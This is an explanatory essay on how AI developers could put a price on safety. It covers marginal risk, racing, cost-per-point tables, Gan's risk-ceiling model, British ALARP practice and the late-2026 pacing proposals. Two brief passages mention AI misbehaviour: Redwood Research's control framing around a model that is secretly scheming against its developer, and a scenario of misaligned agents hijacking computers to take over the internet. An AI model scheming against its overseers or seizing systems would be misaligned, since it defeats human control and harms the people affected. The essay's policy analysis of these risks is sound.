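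A marginal standard can also loosen over time. If ten companies are each allowed to add one percentage point of risk a month because that is small compared with the existing danger, the total could grow by nearly ten points a month. Each increase then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. A company could also split a step that is too risky to pass the test into smaller steps that each pass.

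The greater harm is to cooperation. A developer that joins the race makes the others less willing to slow down, since each has one more rival that might overtake it. In Gan's baseline, going from three companies to four raises the share of computing power that each gives to capability research from 50 to 95 percent. A full estimate of the risk that a third developer adds would have to include how its entry changes what the other two do.

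There is also a moral objection. A laboratory that runs a 1 percent risk each month of starting a pandemic isn't entitled to carry on just because another laboratory is equally careless. Most people accept "others are doing it" as an excuse for small faults, but not for endangering lives. So a developer can use marginal risk to predict the effect of withdrawing, but needs a separate argument to show that going ahead is acceptable.

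### When one developer's spending protects others

The same table gives a reason to share safety methods. Suppose a developer finds a method that raises its chance of making the AI safe from 10 to 11 percent. With three equally matched developers, it has about a one-third chance of being first to build the system, so the risk of catastrophe falls by 0.33 percentage points. If all three use the method, the risk falls by 0.99 points.

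Sharing can even make an investment profitable for the developer's own owners. The measure in the earlier example costs $200 million but is worth $80 million to the owners of an $800 billion company, so they would not buy it. But suppose a catastrophe caused by either of two rivals would also destroy the company, and the measure would reduce each rival's risk by the same amount at no extra cost. Sharing it would then raise its value to the owners to about $240 million, which is more than it costs, and its value to society from $500 million to about $1.5 billion.

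Risk compensation narrows this margin. If the companies lost 26 to 34 percent of the gain by racing faster, as in Gan's model, the protection would be worth only $158 million to $178 million to the owners, and they would again refuse to pay for it on safety grounds alone. Society would still gain about $1 billion. Rivals may also use the shared method instead of safety work they would have paid for themselves, in which case the developer mainly saves them money.

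Sharing a safety method may lower everyone's risk, while sharing a discovery that makes models more capable may help rivals catch up. But Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the jointly best pace, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign competitors, so a company that publishes alone can't count on the same result.

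A developer can also help others by showing that a precaution is affordable, which makes it easier for regulators or the industry to require it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to outside safety audits and regular meetings to set standards, though the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that if every company in the baseline raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would also race faster.

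*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules can backfire when they apply only to the specialists. Suitable rules for both sides let each commit to a level of safety that the other can rely on. The resulting systems are safer and more capable than they would be without regulation.

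## How could a developer set a price for safety in practice?

A developer can set a price for safety by deciding the most it will pay to remove one percentage point of risk and then buying every measure that costs less per point. Companies have begun to publish figures on how much effort they put into safety, but not on how much risk that effort removes.

### What developers disclose about their spending

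In September 2026, Anthropic published some of the most detailed figures on how much computing power goes to safety. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that safety received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The share was 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* instead describes the same 6 to 12 percent as going to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

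Anthropic's stock market filing allows a rough estimate of its safety spending in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical and the percentages apply to this whole amount, Anthropic spent between $360 million and $710 million on computing power for safety in six months, or 2 to 4 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. The true figure could lie outside this range, because Anthropic may not count training a new model as research and does not disclose how it divides computing power between training, research and customers. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

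Staff numbers are no clearer. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in the March article *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 and xAI two or three. The count does not define a safety role, so it is unclear whether it includes people who moderate content or write policy. It is also out of date for Anthropic, which has since moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

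Delay may cost a developer more than the computing power or staff used for safety work. Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei called this substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Neither company put a dollar figure on its delay or estimated how much risk the delay removed.

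Outsiders cannot check the delays either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. But it accepts that the company postponed something, because the share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

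### Buying the most safety per dollar

Redwood Research's safety-usefulness tradeoff model describes how a developer might choose among safety measures. Usefulness is whatever the developer gives up for safety, such as speed or revenue, and the safety budget is the most usefulness it is willing or able to give up. The developer adopts the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost, until it reaches that limit.

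Suppose a company can choose among four measures against separate dangers, so that buying one does not change what the others are worth.

| Measure | Cost | Risk removed (points) | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the model's answers | $20 million | 0.02 | $1 billion |
| Monitoring of its use | $100 million | 0.05 | $2 billion |
| Two more weeks of testing | $1 billion | 0.10 | $10 billion |
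| Stronger protection against theft | $600 million | 0.02 | $30 billion |

With a budget of $1.2 billion, the company buys the first three. An observer who knew these figures could infer that the company values a percentage point of safety at between $10 billion and $30 billion.

Redwood Research gives two reasons why a developer might choose this way. The developer may be reasonable but rushed, sharing the beliefs and values of the people who want it to be safe but having to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks letting the competitor catch up would be disastrous. Alternatively, the developer may care less about the risk but yield to pressure, for example from valuable employees who might quit. If it lets the employees choose changes up to a fixed total cost, they will pick the ones that improve safety the most.

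Both developers might buy the same three measures, but only the first developer's budget is evidence of what safety is worth, because the second's reflects how much trouble its employees can cause. If the most determined employees left and the second developer's budget fell to $200 million, it would drop the tests, even though a percentage point of safety would be worth as much as before.

Even for a reasonable developer, the right price for safety depends on how it measures usefulness. Redwood Research suggests that usefulness could mean the probability that other people cause no catastrophe, and safety the probability that the developer's own AI causes none. A developer that cares only about the total risk of catastrophe should then give up at most one percentage point of usefulness for each percentage point of safety, because giving up more would make a catastrophe more likely.

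Redwood Research's work on controlling AI systems defines safety differently, as the expected utility if the model is scheming (secretly working against its developer), and usefulness as the expected utility if it is not. If a developer thinks the chance of scheming is 10 percent, its overall expected utility is 0.1 × safety + 0.9 × usefulness, so it should give up at most one unit of usefulness to gain nine units of safety. If new evidence raised the chance to 50 percent, it should give up to one unit of usefulness for each unit of safety.

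The model fails when the pressure comes from people who disagree with the company about what is safe. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator, the public or poorly informed staff will buy whatever satisfies them most cheaply. It might choose a visible measure that removes 0.01 points of risk over an obscure one that removes 0.05 points at the same cost. Its spending then reflects how much it values satisfying these people, so dividing that spending by the fall in risk gives a meaningless price for safety. Redwood Research thinks this case may be more important than the simple one.

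### A worked valuation

The two weeks of testing illustrate how to build a price from its parts. A company worth $800 billion runs a 2 percent risk that its new model causes a catastrophe. Its engineers think the tests are equally likely to remove 0.01, 0.05 or 0.24 percentage points of that risk. These estimates average 0.1 points, twice the middle one. Expected value depends on the average, so a company that used the middle estimate would undervalue the tests by half.

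The developer then decides whose losses to count. A catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm to society and destroy 90 percent of the company's value, or $720 billion. Multiplying each loss by the fall in risk gives the tests a value of $5 billion to society and $720 million to the owners.

The multiplier for risk attitude is 1 for diversified shareholders if the catastrophe leaves their other assets unharmed. It is 2.17, at a baseline of 2 percent, for a founder who has a logarithmic value function and whose whole fortune is in the company. For society it is close to 1 if the $5 trillion loss spreads across a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion a year. Loss aversion has no multiplier here because its effect depends on how the company describes the choice.

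Some of society's gain will disappear if the company takes more risks with the safer model or its rivals speed up. A 30 percent deduction fits Gan's model of companies racing each other. The owners' gain needs no deduction for their own company's extra risk-taking, since the company takes those risks only if it gains from doing so.

The tests themselves cost $50 million. The company expects to earn $13 billion from the model in its first year, so a two-week delay would cost it $500 million. It also expects to lose $450 million from customers who move to rivals. The total cost to the owners is $1 billion. Society does not lose the $450 million, which mostly goes to other companies, but customers lose two weeks of benefits worth, say, $500 million more than they would have paid. The total cost to society is $1.05 billion.

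| | Diversified owners | Founder | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $720 billion | $720 billion | $5 trillion |
| Value of removing 0.1 points | $720 million | $720 million | $5 billion |
| Multiplier for risk attitude | 1 | 2.17 | 1 |
| Deduction for others' reactions and bolder use | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Value of the tests | $0.72 billion | $1.56 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Cost | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
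| Net gain | −$0.28 billion | $0.56 billion | $2.45 billion |

*The founder's column shows the decision the founder would want the whole company to make.*

This gives a price of $7.2 billion per percentage point for the diversified owners and $35 billion for society. The company would buy only the filter and the monitoring from the earlier list at the owners' price, but all four measures at society's price.

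### Which input matters most

The second table starts from society's value of $3.5 billion and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Value of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the catastrophe | $300 billion to $39 trillion | $0.2 billion to $27 billion |
| Fall in risk | 0.01 to 0.24 points | $0.35 billion to $8.4 billion |
| Whose losses count | Owners only, or everyone | $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion |
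| Deduction for reactions | 60% to none | $2 billion to $5 billion |
| Multiplier for risk attitude | 1 to 2.17 | $3.5 billion to $7.6 billion |

The answer depends most on how severe the catastrophe would be. The low figure represents the kind of disaster that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears could come within 6 to 12 months, in which a swarm of misaligned AI agents takes over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The high figure adds a 1-in-100 chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone. The tests would then lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which at $10 million per life is worth $34 billion to Americans alone, before the deduction.

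Only the first three inputs can change the decision, because the value of the tests stays above their cost of $1.05 billion throughout the other two ranges. A company with time to study only one of these questions should therefore not choose its attitude to risk. Research cannot settle the choice of whose losses to count, but the company can learn more about the fall in risk.

A developer can calculate the value of such research. On average, the tests lose the diversified owners money, but running them would gain the owners $730 million if the true reduction were 0.24 points. A trial that revealed the true reduction in advance would have a one-third chance of showing that figure, so it would be worth up to about $240 million to them. It would be worth almost as much to society, which could skip the tests if the trial showed that they remove only 0.01 points.

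### A price or a ceiling

A price fixes what the developer will pay for each point of risk removed, but not how much risk will remain. A ceiling fixes the final level of risk, whatever that costs. Either could produce the same result if everyone knew how much risk each dollar of safety work would remove.

Suppose the baseline risk is 2 percent and each $10 billion of safety spending halves the remaining risk. At a price of $35 billion per percentage point of risk, the developer should spend $22.8 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.41 percent. A risk ceiling of 0.41 percent would lead to the same spending. But if safety work proves half as productive, so that each halving costs $20 billion, the price and the ceiling lead to different amounts of spending.

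| Rule | Spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $35 billion per point | $25.6 billion | 0.82% |
| Ceiling of 0.41 percent | $45.6 billion | 0.41% |

The risk doubles and spending hardly changes under the price, while spending doubles under the ceiling. If $35 billion is the right price, the ceiling wastes money, because the developer spends an extra $20 billion for a reduction in risk worth $14.4 billion. But if a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the developer thinks, the same reduction is worth $144 billion and the ceiling is much better. The price rule therefore depends on a good estimate of the harm, which was the least certain input in the worked valuation.

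A ceiling gives a developer no reason to do better than it requires. A developer just below a ceiling of 0.41 percent could refuse a safety measure that cost almost nothing.

Both rules also need an honest estimate of the risk. If a law limited the risk of AI takeover that a company could create each year, companies would look for the cheapest ways to be safe. But Redwood Research considers such a law implausible. It expects the real risk to be around 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than debating whether to allow 10 percent or 20. If a company were assessed as within the limit, Redwood Research would suspect the risk assessment rather than the limit.

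### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

A ceiling on risk can cause long delays, which regulators also want to limit. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk each leading company may create, for example at 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors. If three companies reached that limit every month, the total risk over a year would be about 30 percent. The group also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped advancing. Gan therefore requires every stage of development to arrive no more than 12 months late.

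Whether both promises are possible depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, a lab divides its growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Catastrophe arrives at a monthly rate, the hazard, equal to

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where *S* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. State hazard comes from running a model at its present level of capability, and step hazard comes from moving up to a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both.

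Gan takes most of the key numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control) over those months is 75 percent. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the group's view that a strict safety regime would cut this chance to about 40 percent. At that productivity, a month of research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The ceiling in the scenario is about 1.6 percent per company per month, or 4.9 percent for three companies.

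Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the last model would be 57 times this ceiling. Even if the lab used all its computing power for safety, the number of months it would need to close that gap is

ln(57) ÷ (0.236 × *a*) = 17.2 ÷ *a*,

where 0.236 is the fastest possible monthly growth in *S* at the fitted productivity, and *a* is the true productivity as a multiple of the fitted one. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If *a* is below 0.57, it cannot keep both promises by any method.

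A productivity of 0.57 may still be too low, because the lab also has to develop its models. Gan describes a plan that works at 0.69 or higher. The lab uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At a productivity of 0.69, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at the fitted full speed to 8 percent. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

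This plan reduces the value of services to customers over five years by 13 percent. The figure is that low only because most of the value comes in the later years, when the lab has far more computing power. For the first 30 months, customers get nothing. A company that depends on revenue could hardly survive this, so the plan is better read as an estimate of what is technically possible than as advice to a developer.

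If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a plan that gives up less service is enough. The lab pauses for 7.5 months and continues to serve customers afterward. It loses 4.1 percent of its services over five years, but about half of those in the first two years, and the risk falls to 8 percent. At the fitted productivity, the plan that gives up more service would lower the risk to 2 percent.

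Reducing the risk from 75 to 8 percent sacrifices 0.06 percent of five-year services per point of risk. Reducing it further, from 8 to 2 percent, sacrifices about 1.5 percent per point, some 24 times as much. A developer that only has to meet the ceiling would stop at 8 percent, while one that sets a price would compare the 1.5 percent loss with the value of a point of safety and might well reduce the risk further.

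Gan also compares the ceiling with rules that set how a lab uses its computing power, such as a minimum share for safety research. Unlike a ceiling, these rules fix the dates of development and let the risk vary. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that gives 25 percent of computing power to safety and 7.7 percent to capability research raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model.

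The timing of a delay matters too. With the fitted numbers, a 12-month pause at the start, with the research computing power moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Starting in the ninth month is better if safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of what the lab learns early on becomes useless later, but either change alone makes little difference.

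All these figures depend on the assumptions of one scenario, and Gan calls them judgments, not estimates. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when Gan lowers the 75 percent figure to 25, 10 or 5 percent and tightens the ceiling in proportion, but they change with the pace of development. If development takes 36 months at full speed, they fall to 0.50 and 0.59, and the plan reduces five-year services by 43 percent. The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard. Even if both hold, the ceiling alone guarantees little, because a hazard that stayed at the limit for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk.

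### Gross disproportion

Nuclear and industrial safety regulators in Britain combine a ceiling on risk with a price for reducing it. British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory.

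The law does not set a number for gross disproportion. In the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested for the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs could exceed benefits by a factor of 2 where the risk to the public is low, and by a factor of 10 where it is high. In the worked valuation, these factors would raise society's price from $35 billion per point to between $70 billion and $350 billion. With any factor above 3, the company would have to run the tests even if they removed only 0.01 points, the engineers' lowest estimate.

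The factor works like a multiplier for risk aversion, but it has a different justification. An operator that profits from exposing others to danger should have to show that a precaution is not worthwhile, and doubt about the figures should count in favor of the people at risk. Being short of money also does not exempt a company from the test, which removes the excuse that limited liability gives it. The argument against a high factor is that it can make a company spend $10 to prevent $1 of harm when the money could do more good elsewhere. If the estimate of the harm already allows for the worst cases, a high factor counts the same uncertainty twice.

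Above a certain level of risk, British regulators stop weighing costs against benefits. The Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death of more than 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. If one AI catastrophe in 100 would kill everyone, a release with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe gives each person a 1-in-5,000 chance of dying. That single release carries twice the risk allowed for a whole year, and the two weeks of testing would hardly change it. In the AI Futures Project's example, a 1 percent monthly risk of existential catastrophe would be more than 1,000 times the limit if the catastrophe were extinction.

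### The pacing proposals of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed rules for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, though never zero, and outlines a law to slow development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and prefers this to limits on computing power. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no values for them. This part of the plan works like a ceiling, because a developer cannot go on until it improves its safeguards, however long that takes.

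Another part fixes the length of the delay instead. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, but could use it for safety work in the meantime. The risk that remains after the wait depends on how productive that safety work is, as it does under Gan's fixed rules. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of this wait.

Amodei's plan also keeps a price on harm, in the form of liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, approvingly quotes Amodei saying that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Limited liability makes this price too low for the largest catastrophes, and Amodei agrees that liability alone is not enough.

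OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the model does. It would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But two models with the same perplexity can carry very different risks, so the safeguards would have to provide most of the protection. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

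Neither proposal can succeed quickly unless safety research is productive. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement. In Gan's terms, the two disagree about *a*. If Lifland is right, governments will have to give up either a strict ceiling or a one-year limit on delay, unless they persuade rivals to slow down too.

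Shared rules would also lower the cost of safety to a single company. OpenAI argues for common standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. In the worked valuation, the diversified owners rejected the tests because the tests cost $1 billion and were worth only $720 million to them. Of that cost, $450 million came from losing customers to rivals during the delay. If every company had to delay by the same two weeks, those customers would have little reason to leave. The cost would fall to about $550 million, and even owners who count only their own losses would want the tests.
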